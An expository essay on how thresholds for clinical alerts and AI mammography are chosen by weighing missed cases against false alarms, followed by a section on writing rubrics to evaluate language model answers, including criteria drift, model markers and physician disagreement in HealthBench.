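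Neither study tested whether the alerts saved lives, and even the death rate among sepsis patients depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert using Epic's model. That study identified sepsis patients from billing codes. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 recorded patients die, a death rate of 20%. If the alert makes staff more aware of sepsis and they also record 50 milder cases, of whom two die, the rate falls to about 15% without anyone having been saved.

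### Choosing a definition for an alert

Doctors and other health specialists have defined sepsis in several ways for different purposes, so "let the doctors define it" is incomplete advice. Researchers wanted Sepsis-3 to identify infected patients who were likely to die. Medicare needs a rule it can apply to every hospital, and the CDC needs one that gives comparable counts from year to year. A definition can serve any of these purposes well and still be a poor guide to when a nurse should leave one patient to check on another.

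A hospital manager also has a financial reason to prefer SEP-1, since Medicare uses it to judge the hospital. SEP-1 may be a sensible choice if the alert is meant to improve the hospital's reported performance. If the alert is meant to get treatment to patients sooner, the clinicians who will answer it should choose the definition. They should also decide which orders show that a colleague has already recognized the problem, so that engineers can report results for the period before those orders.

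The clinicians could also read a sample of patient records and mark the cases where an earlier visit would have changed the treatment. This review is slow, and the clinicians will sometimes disagree, but it would catch some untreated patients whom all the automated definitions in these studies are liable to miss.

Whichever definition they choose, they should record its date and the exact query, because definitions change. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* explains that specialists have updated the SOFA score to SOFA-2, with new cut-offs and newer drugs and devices. A revision of the Adult Sepsis Event was also under consideration when Dutta and colleagues published their study. If a hospital adopts a revised definition, its alert's measured performance could change immediately, even with the same software and patients.

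## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Even after a hospital has defined sepsis, someone has to choose the score at which the software alerts a nurse. That threshold determines how many cases are missed and how many alarms are false. Accuracy data can't show which balance is best, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary visit from the nurse. Whoever sets the threshold makes that comparison, often without noticing.

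### Net benefit

In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a method that makes the comparison between missed cases and false alarms explicit. It starts from p, the lowest risk at which a person would want to act. Someone who would send a nurse to at most 20 patients to find one with sepsis has a p of 1 in 20, or 5%. Someone who would stop at five patients has a p of 20%.

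At a risk of exactly p, acting and not acting are equally good. The chance of a correct alert times its benefit must then equal the chance of a false alarm times its harm, so a false alarm does p/(1 − p) times as much harm as a correct alert does good. This gives the formula:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of correct alerts and FP the number of false ones. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare the weight on false alarms to an exchange rate. A merchant who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars must convert one currency to the other before calculating the profit.

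The University of Michigan's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* show how much p matters. Of the patients analyzed, 4.1% had sepsis. The researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of them, and 83% of the patients without sepsis triggered no alert. So among 1,000 patients, 41 have sepsis, and the model catches about 25 of them while raising false alerts for about 163 of the other 959.

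| p | Patients worth checking to find one case | Weight of a false alert | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1/19 | 25 − 163/19 ≈ +16 |
| 20% | 5 | 1/4 | 25 − 163/4 ≈ −16 |

For the person with a p of 5%, the alert is as good as one that finds 16 patients with sepsis and never gives a false alarm. For the person with a p of 20%, the hospital would do better to switch it off. They agree about how many patients have sepsis and how many alerts are false, and disagree only about how much harm a false alert does, so a more precise study of the model's accuracy wouldn't settle their disagreement.

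The net benefit is zero when p is about 13%, which is also the alert's positive predictive value, the share of alerted patients who have sepsis. The break-even p always equals the positive predictive value, so an alert does more good than harm for anyone whose p is below that value. But about 2% of the patients who don't trigger an alert have sepsis, so someone with a p below 2% should want nurses to check everybody. People whose p is between 2% and 13% can disagree a good deal about false alarms and still agree to use this alert.

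A person with a p of 20% might reasonably ask for a higher threshold instead of no alert. But the hospital can't just set the threshold to 20, because the model's scores aren't probabilities, as Dutta and colleagues point out. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so an analyst has to use local records to work out what risk each score represents. Whether the alert is worth having can also depend on the hospital. At Oregon Health & Science University, 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, so the person who rejected the Michigan alert should want the one in Oregon.

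These figures count patients, but a nurse has to deal with alerts, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Michigan staff would have to answer or mute about 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A nurse willing to make 20 checks to find one case would accept the alert based on the patient count but reject it based on the alert count.

Engineers sometimes use a formula to choose the threshold. One common formula maximizes the sum of sensitivity, the share of cases caught, and specificity, the share of people without the condition who don't trigger an alert. This amounts to setting p equal to the share of patients who have the condition, so the formula is less neutral than it looks. At Mass General Brigham, where 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, it means accepting up to 33 false alerts for one correct one. That may be reasonable, but the formula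 would allow fewer false alerts per correct one in a hospital with more sepsis, and nurses and patients would see no reason for the difference.

### Whose p should count

The value of p depends partly on facts. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of patients. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, a patient should take the drug when her risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, p would fall to 5%. Doctors and statisticians should estimate these effects. But if a patient dreads a stroke twice as much as a heart attack, her p for the original drug should be 20%, and a trial can't show that her preference is wrong.

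In that example, the same person gets the benefit and the harm. A sepsis alert divides them among several people:

- A patient who may have sepsis could die if nobody comes, and an unnecessary visit costs her very little. For herself, she should want a p close to zero.
- The nurse has to answer the false alerts. If each takes ten minutes, 163 of them take about 27 hours.
- The other patients on the ward lose the nurse's attention during those hours, and one of them may be sicker than the patient who triggered the alert.
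- The hospital pays for the nurse's time and for any tests and antibiotics that follow.

The nurse's p partly reflects her own tiredness, which matters but shouldn't outweigh a death. It also reflects what she would have been doing otherwise, which she knows better than anyone. A false alarm at three in the afternoon on a well-staffed ward may delay a cup of tea. At three in the morning, it may delay pain relief for someone who has just had surgery. A fixed threshold treats these delays as equally harmful.

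A payer can also reach a different conclusion from a patient. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compares ways of reading mammograms. Letting AI read them alone produced the greatest health gains and left 85 cancers undetected, compared with 144, but it led to 4,097 false positives and cost an extra 1.35 million Singapore dollars. The analysis favoured having AI assist radiologists, which was better value for money. A woman whose main fear is a missed cancer might well have chosen AI alone.

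Nobody on the ward has a good claim to set the sepsis threshold alone. The fairest threshold is probably the one patients would choose if they didn't know which bed they would be in, because they would have to consider both the chance of having sepsis and the chance of waiting while the nurse checks someone else. They would need nurses to tell them how long a check takes and what other work it displaces.

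### What patients and professionals accept

Researchers have measured how many false alarms people will accept, mostly in cancer screening. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked 75 older patients and 50 bowel-imaging staff (doctors, nurses and radiographers) to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The standard version caught 85% of cancers and the enhanced version caught 95%, or one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened. Over a series of questions, the enhanced scan produced increasing numbers of false positives, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera). The researchers looked for the point at which people switched back to the standard scan.

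The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, while the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the figures were 6 for professionals and 22 for patients. Patients were also willing to pay more than professionals for a scan that caught more cancers, though their household incomes were much lower.

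It's hard to know how literally to take the patients' limit of 4,250. The researchers told patients that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 person in 500, so 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations. The limit also implies that the patients should skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. If colonoscopy misses no cancers, giving it to all 5,000 people would find 1.5 more cancers than the standard scan and add about 4,740 unnecessary procedures, or 3,160 per extra cancer, which is within the patients' limit but far above the professionals'.

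The groups may differ partly because professionals see what happens after a false positive. The patients also had more reason to worry about bowel cancer themselves, since they were all 55 or older and all but one of the professionals were under 55. Boone and colleagues ask whose weighting researchers should use and leave the question open.

People also seem to react strongly to small increases in missed cancers. *Public preferences for using quantitative faecal immunochemical test versus colonoscopy* describes a survey of 1,057 adults in England, who imagined having symptoms of bowel cancer and chose between colonoscopy and a stool test they could do at home. When each test missed 1% of cancers, 70% preferred the home test, but only 40% did when the home test missed one more cancer.

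Evidence on AI is newer and less direct. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose between hypothetical programmes that used AI in different ways. About 40% cared most about accuracy, 42% were strongly against AI and 18% had concerns about it. On average, participants would accept AI in place of one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram if results came 10 days sooner. For them to accept AI picking out the lowest-risk mammograms, which no radiologist would then read, results would have to come 21 days sooner, which no programme could offer because the normal wait is about two weeks.

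The survey can't show how many false alarms women would accept from AI, so a programme that used the results to choose a threshold would still have to guess that number. To keep the questions simple, the researchers described accuracy as the share of radiologists the AI outperformed, without separating missed cancers from false alarms.

### Whether lay people can weigh the errors

One objection to using patients' preferences is that most people don't understand these trade-offs, so their answers mean little. Boone and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Three of the 75 patients couldn't complete the task. When someone accepted the highest number of false positives, the researchers showed them extra slides about the possible harms, and about a third of those people then changed their answer. Even after the slides, 27 patients and three professionals still chose the enhanced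 cancer scan no matter how many false positives it produced, and people who did so tended to have less education.

The slides explained real harms, so a person who changes her mind after seeing them is reasoning as she should. Still, a preference that changes after a few slides is a poor basis for a national programme. Researchers should therefore explain the harms before asking for a preference, and a hospital should be suspicious of any survey that leaves out the explanation.

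Pearce and colleagues built two checks into their survey. In one question, one programme was plainly better than the other, and 91% of participants chose it. The researchers also repeated a question, and 74% gave the same answer both times, but someone guessing at random between the two options would match half the time. If everyone either had a fixed preference or guessed, about 48% had a fixed preference. This probably understates how many had real preferences, since a thoughtful person may also waver between two programmes she likes almost equally. An average over 800 such people can still be fairly stable, but a single answer from one patient is weak evidence of what she wants.

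Many participants also lacked basic facts, though one sentence is enough to explain them. Only 16% fully knew that Australia's programme recalls about 500 of every 10,000 women for more tests and that about 60 of those recalled have breast cancer.

Discussion groups allow more time for explanation. For *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) showed 40 Australian women three short videos about screening, AI and the evidence on its performance, and answered their questions online. The women then spent 90 minutes in small groups discussing four ways of using AI. They argued about whether a missed cancer or a false alarm was worse, and some changed their minds. Women who most wanted to avoid false alarms tended to prefer the options that produced fewer of them in the evidence they had seen, as we would expect if they understood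 the question.

Other women did not change their minds. Some wanted a radiologist to look at every mammogram whatever the evidence showed, a value that a screening programme can respect or overrule. Some said AI would have to be 100% accurate. No radiologist meets that standard, and someone should explain this to the women before counting their demand as a preference.

The groups had a higher share of university graduates than the population. The researchers excluded women who had had breast cancer or had seen it in a close relative or friend, because having cancer changes how people see screening. But this meant nobody in the discussion could describe from experience what a late diagnosis is like.

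None of these studies compared how stable patients' and professionals' answers were over time, so they give no evidence that a doctor would pick the same threshold a few days later.

### A trial with several measures of success

A better system can sometimes make the choice between errors easier. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scoring below 10, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made the final decision. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, unlike in the sorting system that the Australians disliked.

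*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The two groups were almost the same size, so the counts are easy to compare.

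| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Whom it matters to most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Women whose cancer is easier to treat early |
| Cancers diagnosed after screening had missed them or before the next round | About 82 | About 93 | Women who had received a clear result |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | Women without cancer, the great majority |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | Radiologists, and whoever pays them |

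With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms. Almost anyone would accept that exchange, whatever their p, so patients and professionals who disagree about false alarms don't have to settle their disagreement before using this system. They would have to settle it if the programme lowered the threshold to find still more cancers. False alarms can also do harm beyond a few weeks of anxiety. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* notes that women who have had one are less likely to return for later screening, even though their long-term risk of breast cancer is higher.

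Overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, makes the exchange look less certain. Published estimates of its frequency in breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A woman with such a cancer may have unnecessary surgery, yet the net benefit formula counts her as a correct detection. Her cancer also raises the measured sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

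Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, a drop that could be due to chance. If AI had mainly found cancers that were about to cause trouble, the drop should have been much larger. The other 65 or so extra cancers might have turned up at a later screening, many years later or never.

Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think most of the extra cancers mattered. Many were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the number of the least aggressive cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel also took the results to suggest a real benefit. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next round of screening should help show whether AI found cancers earlier or added to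 overdiagnosis. Earlier detection should leave fewer cancers for radiologists to find in the women who had AI-supported screening, whereas overdiagnosis would not reduce the number.

Women can weigh overdiagnosis too if asked about it. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) had 250 women choose between tests that differed in deaths, false positives, missed cancers and overdiagnosis. A survey that covers only cancers found lets people assume that finding a cancer always helps.

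The Swedish researchers also had to set their main criterion for success in advance: cancers diagnosed after a clear result should be at most 20% more common with AI. They were 12% less common, and the statistical uncertainty ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the system passed. A 20% increase would have meant about 35 more such cancers for every 100,000 women. Some margin is defensible, because a programme short of radiologists may gain a great deal from 44% less reading. But the women would have borne the extra cancers, and a group like the one Popic and colleagues brought together could discuss whether 35 is too many.

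## Writing marking criteria for open-ended answers

Researchers can count missed cancers and false alarms because doctors eventually learn who had cancer. There is no equivalent way to learn whether a language model gave good advice about breakfast, a good hint to a pupil stuck on an equation, or a good summary of a court filing. Two good answers may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad answer may contain no false statements.

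People write rubrics to define when an open-ended answer is good enough. A rubric is a list of marking criteria, often with points. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes test questions, rubrics and pass marks as the form that requirements increasingly take for software built on language models. Whoever writes the rubric may therefore also be writing the software's requirements.

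### How a rubric works

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, used a request from someone who wants to eat less added sugar and more fibre. The user is considering a cinnamon cereal for breakfast and asks whether it is a good choice, what allergens it contains and what to eat instead.

The table shows how a rubric for this request might work. One of the study's dietitians supplied the limits for sugar and fibre, as percentages of the "daily value" on American food labels. The points and the two answers are invented. Answer A is friendly and well laid out but recommends a sugary granola. Answer B is a dense paragraph that recommends a suitable cereal.

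| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the cereal suits this user, and why | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suggests only cereals with at least 10% of the daily value for fibre | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names the allergens | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses plain words and a clear layout | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives a false nutrition figure | −3 | 0 | 0 |
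| Total out of 14 | | 10 | 12 |

Answer B wins. But if the sugar limit were worth two points and the layout four, answer A would win by 12 to 10. If the pass mark is 10, both answers pass, including the one that recommends sugary granola to a person trying to avoid sugar. A team that finds this unacceptable should make the sugar limit compulsory, so that good layout can't make up for breaking it.

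*RubriX* (2026) describes rubrics that ask for a rating from 1 to 5 or a count of errors instead. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no items for each request before seeing any answers. Each item had to contain only one condition. The fifth row of the table breaks this one-condition rule, because an answer can use plain words and still have a poor layout.

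People can't mark thousands of answers every time an engineer changes the system, so developers often get another model to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers, using pairs where they already knew which answer people preferred. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Guessing would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time. The best model markers picked it about 58% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves and 85% of the time with rubrics written by people.

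One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3%. The test used human preferences as its standard, which gave human rubrics an advantage, but the savings example is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

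A model can also misapply a good rubric. In one case, a model marked both answers as failing a compulsory requirement, then picked the one that met four of the five items. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The verdicts should have reversed too, but only 17% did with a Gemma model and 32% with a LLaMA model. Another model had written the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked a number by hand. A team should compare a model's marks with a person's on a sample of answers before relying on the model.

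### What each group wrote

Szymanski and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the criteria that different groups write. They recruited five dietitians, with an average of 12 years' experience, and five school mathematics teachers, with an average of eight. They also recruited ten lay people who had once had help from a dietitian, a tutor or a teaching assistant. Each participant spent about ten minutes writing criteria for each of three requests in one field. They then read three answers from different language models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. Five language models did the same task.

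In one request, a 35-year-old man weighing 230 pounds asked which diets would help him lose weight. He also wanted to gain muscle. The groups' criteria included these:

- A dietitian: "Should not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting."
- A lay person: "Should contain examples of high protein, low sugar food options."
- A model: "The response advises against any potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans."

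A marker can't apply the model's criterion without already knowing which diets are harmful, though it sounds the most responsible. Anyone can apply the dietitian's, but it could still be wrong. Another dietitian might have no objection to intermittent fasting, and the researchers didn't ask the five to agree on a list. The lay person wanted something to take to a shop.

These examples are fairly typical. Professionals set numerical limits, tried to prevent misconceptions, and often asked for things that weren't in the request, such as questions about a person's history with food. Lay people wanted clear explanations, a readable layout and food they could afford. The models mostly restated the request in general terms.

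Professionals and models sometimes wrote opposing criteria. In one case, a pupil had done the first step of an equation and asked for hints without the answer. A teacher's criterion called for the response to stop after one more step, so that the pupil would try it before going on. A model's criterion called for a step-by-step breakdown of what came next. This would reward a fuller answer, which is probably worse teaching.

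The division between the groups looks less clear in the counts. The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria that each participant or model wrote on four topics, before and after reading the answers. The after-reading average includes only new or revised criteria, so a fall doesn't mean that people abandoned their earlier ones.

| Topic | Dietitians | Lay people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
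| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Understandable wording | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Lay people wrote nothing about whether a diet was safe, even after reading the answers, which is a strong reason not to leave a nutrition rubric to them. But after reading the answers, dietitians wrote more about understandable wording than lay people did. They evidently cared about it, and may have taken it for granted until they saw answers that lacked it.

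Each group had only five people, so one talkative dietitian could shift these averages a lot. Nine of the ten lay people had university degrees, so the study provides little evidence of what people who struggle to read would ask for. The people who judged the tutoring requests were adults looking back on their schooldays, not current pupils.

The comparison probably put the models at a disadvantage. They dated from 2024 or earlier and received only a short instruction to write true-or-false criteria, whereas an interviewer asked the human participants questions about what a response should include. Better instructions can help. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), researchers had a model write criteria from the viewpoints of several imagined roles, then pooled them. The pooled criteria beat the strongest competing method by 3 to 16 percentage points. However, Zhang and colleagues tested newer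 models than Szymanski's team did, and human rubrics still did much better.

Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether using anyone's criteria improved a system. The study therefore can't show that a chatbot built to satisfy a dietitian's rubric would give people better advice, even if that rubric looks better than a model's to a reader who trusts dietitians.

### Criteria drift

The dietitian who ruled out ketogenic diets later added, "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling." One of the answers had recommended both. She presumably held this view all along but didn't think to write it down until she saw the mistake.

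In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they mark outputs. They watched nine people who build software with language models, most of whom were checking how well a model picked out names from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but had to mark outputs to find out what their criteria were. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

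Some participants added criteria when they met a new kind of mistake, as the dietitian did. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

That second kind of change is more worrying. The participants may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. The difference hardly matters for a list of names from tweets. But if a hospital's rubric changes from "names every drug the patient is allergic to" to "names most of them", somebody should have to justify the change in writing, and the team should mark the earlier answers again under the new rule.

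Reading answers can also narrow people's attention. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, the three groups' criteria became more alike after everyone had read the same outputs, because people wrote about what they had just read. One answer began by saying the cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then added a criterion that the verdict should come "right away". That criterion is sensible, but if all three answers had left out any question about the user's medication, reading them might have made everyone less likely to think of it.

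Even experienced professionals may be unable to list everything they look for. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model produce work of three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then either marked the work with rubrics that other lawyers had written or compared two pieces and chose the better one. Within each task, the comparisons matched the intended order much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the rubrics. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

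The advantage was smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons favoured the better piece 67% of the time and rubrics 54%. The intended order came from the instructions given to the model, so the rubrics may have reflected real merits that didn't match that order. Still, the lawyers seem to have noticed differences that the written criteria left out. A choice between two documents doesn't tell an engineer what to fix, so a team could ask the lawyer why she preferred one and turn her reason into a criterion.

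People's standards also shift over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It includes only models that had stayed the same. For 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, voters rated both answers bad in 15.5% of votes in the first year and 23.3% in the second. Individual voters also became harsher, but in 2024 they preferred the stronger model as often as before. A criterion such as "90% of users find the answer acceptable" can therefore become harder to meet even if the system doesn't change. To detect this, a team can keep some old answers and have people mark them again alongside the new ones.

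### When to ask each group

Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking professionals for criteria before they see any output, and again afterwards if the budget allows. This seems right, because their early criteria contain knowledge that the answers might not bring to mind, and the second session catches mistakes that nobody predicted. It also fits the rule about writing rubrics before seeing answers, provided the team treats the first version as a draft.

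They would involve lay people only during ordinary usability testing, once there are outputs to try. This is cheap, but it comes too late to use some of what lay people know. In nutrition, the lay participants asked for a clear layout before they had read any outputs, while the dietitians thought of it only afterwards. Someone who can't afford the recommended food can also say so before engineers build anything.

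Lay people may have more to say about an answer after they have followed its advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes eight people who rated models' answers and rated them again about two days later. Some changed their ratings after trying a suggestion, such as a recipe, and seeing how it turned out. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a rating given on first reading can't take into account how the suggestion turned out.

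Models are useful for routine parts of the job, such as checking that a rubric covers everything in the request and helping to turn a vague wish into a criterion that a marker can apply. They should check coverage without seeing the answers, because Szymanski and colleagues found that models tended to build criteria around whatever an answer already contained, including its errors.

The practitioners' guide *evals faq* suggests making one domain expert a "benevolent dictator" over quality and reviewing 20 to 50 outputs by hand after each significant change. One person can decide quickly and keep the marking consistent. But the system will inherit that person's blind spots, so the expert should at least see criteria from a colleague and a few users before settling the rubric.

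### Requirements decisions inside a prompt

An engineer can override even a carefully planned rubric by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model usually receives along with each user's message. Suppose the algebra tutor's prompt says "give one hint and wait". Test users complain that this is slow, so an engineer changes it to "explain the remaining steps". The edit takes a few seconds and overturns the teacher's decision about how the pupil should learn.

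For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people who build agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. The interviewees disagreed about whether writing a prompt was a matter of requirements or implementation. One called it "a requirements decision" and another "a technical/implementation tweak". A third thought it was more of an implementation choice but still belonged in the requirements stage.

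A team that sees a prompt as requirements has a reason to show changes to the client, whereas few engineers would ask a client to approve a technical tweak. Cannavale and colleagues favor treating prompts as requirements, and advise teams to keep a record of prompt versions and review them with the people who have a stake in the system.

They also describe how teams discover requirements by watching an agent fail. One team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement that the agent avoid unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release. Another interviewee thought that defining requirements and defining evaluation criteria should be the same activity. Discovering requirements through failures is criteria drift at the scale of a whole project, and it gives engineers a great deal of influence because they are usually the first to see the failures.

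Clients normally had the final say. But one interviewee said that clients decided "after we give them all the information and stats", and another said that a language model often generated the team's test questions. A school could therefore approve an AI tutor because it scored well on questions that no teacher had written or read.

The evidence is what people said about their own work, and the researchers didn't inspect any prompts. Of the 36 interviewees, 26 were developers, so clients' views are largely missing. Cannavale and colleagues also expect their account to fit less well in heavily regulated or safety-critical fields, which would include much of medicine.

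A teacher doesn't have time to approve every edit to a prompt. But if the rubric includes her criterion that the tutor stops after one step, and someone marks a sample of answers after each edit, a version that makes the tutor continue past that step will fail. The engineer then has to ask her whether the criterion should change.

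## Checking criteria written by professionals

The teacher's criterion helps pupils only if other teachers would apply it in much the same way and the rubric covers the mistakes that matter. Medicine is a good field for checking both conditions because several teams have studied the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in May 2025.

### How HealthBench works

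HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with clinicians. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make a model fail. OpenAI selected difficult ones. Its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria.

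Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rubrics Fail* that physicians wrote about 86% of the criteria, each for one particular conversation. The rest come from a list of 34 general "consensus" criteria, each of which applies to a conversation if at least two-thirds of the clinicians consulted thought it relevant.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer gets 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A marking model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is:

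score = points from all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points and a penalty of 8. An answer that earns the 7 and the 3 scores 10/15, or 67%. If it also triggers the penalty, it scores 2/15, or 13%.

The marking model seems to apply the criteria about as well as a physician does. Agnoli and colleagues repeated one of OpenAI's checks on 3,000 examples and found that the model's agreement with physicians was 0.707, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves.

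HealthBench Professional followed in 2026. It has 525 tasks from doctors' own work, such as planning a patient's care, writing notes and finding evidence. Its rubrics have about two criteria per task, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

### How often doctors disagree

OpenAI also asked physicians to mark many answers against the 34 consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians marked each pairing of an answer with a criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairings.

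The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of them, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict but were far from unanimous.

Differences in how strictly individual doctors marked explained only 2.4% of the variance in the marks (a measure of how much they differ). Removing the votes of seven outlying doctors lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Another 15.8% of the variance came from the criteria, since some are harder to meet than others.

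The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Part of this reflects differences between the answers rather than disagreement, because some answers met a criterion that others failed. The rest comes from doctors marking the same case differently. No doctor marked a case twice, so nobody can tell how much of this second part reflects lasting differences of opinion and how much reflects doctors who would have decided differently on another day.

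These figures suggest that a hospital would gain little by searching for better-calibrated doctors, but it could ask more doctors about each answer. Suppose 70% of all doctors would say that an answer meets a criterion. A single doctor will give the minority verdict 30% of the time, a majority vote of three doctors will do so 22% of the time, and a vote of nine 10% of the time. More votes make the marks more repeatable, but if doctors are evenly divided, asking a hundred of them will only show that they disagree.

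The other option is to write better cases. Physicians had labelled some of the conversations by what was uncertain in them. The markers disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% when only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was.

Doctors can easily agree that an answer should include the fact that the evidence is mixed. It is harder for them to agree on how to mark an answer to a parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. One doctor may insist that the answer include a question about weight, while another is satisfied with a table of doses.

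Borgohain and Mariathas note that missing information explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so most of it would remain. However, that percentage describes how well the label predicts individual splits, and it makes the possible gain look smaller than it is. If the unclear cases had split as rarely as the clear ones, there would have been about 30% fewer splits among these 8,526 cases. This assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, but conversations that lack information may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

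The team should keep some vague questions when it improves the cases, because real patients leave things out, and a test made up only of complete questions can't measure whether a chatbot asks for the information it needs. The team can keep the parent's question and write a criterion listing what the chatbot should ask about.

### Planted errors

Doctors could agree on a set of criteria that overlooks a dangerous mistake. To look for such gaps, Farrow and colleagues had one of OpenAI's models answer 500 HealthBench questions. A second model planted a single error in an answer, such as a wrong dose, and left the rest nearly unchanged. Many answers suited several of the 13 types of error, which gave 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers. The marking model scored both answers in each pair against the physicians' rubric.

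Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist checked whether errors of this kind mattered, with two of them reviewing each of 117 pairs. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One altered answer suggested aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome, for a child with an ear infection. The reviewers saw the altered words highlighted, so the study doesn't show that they would have noticed the errors unaided.

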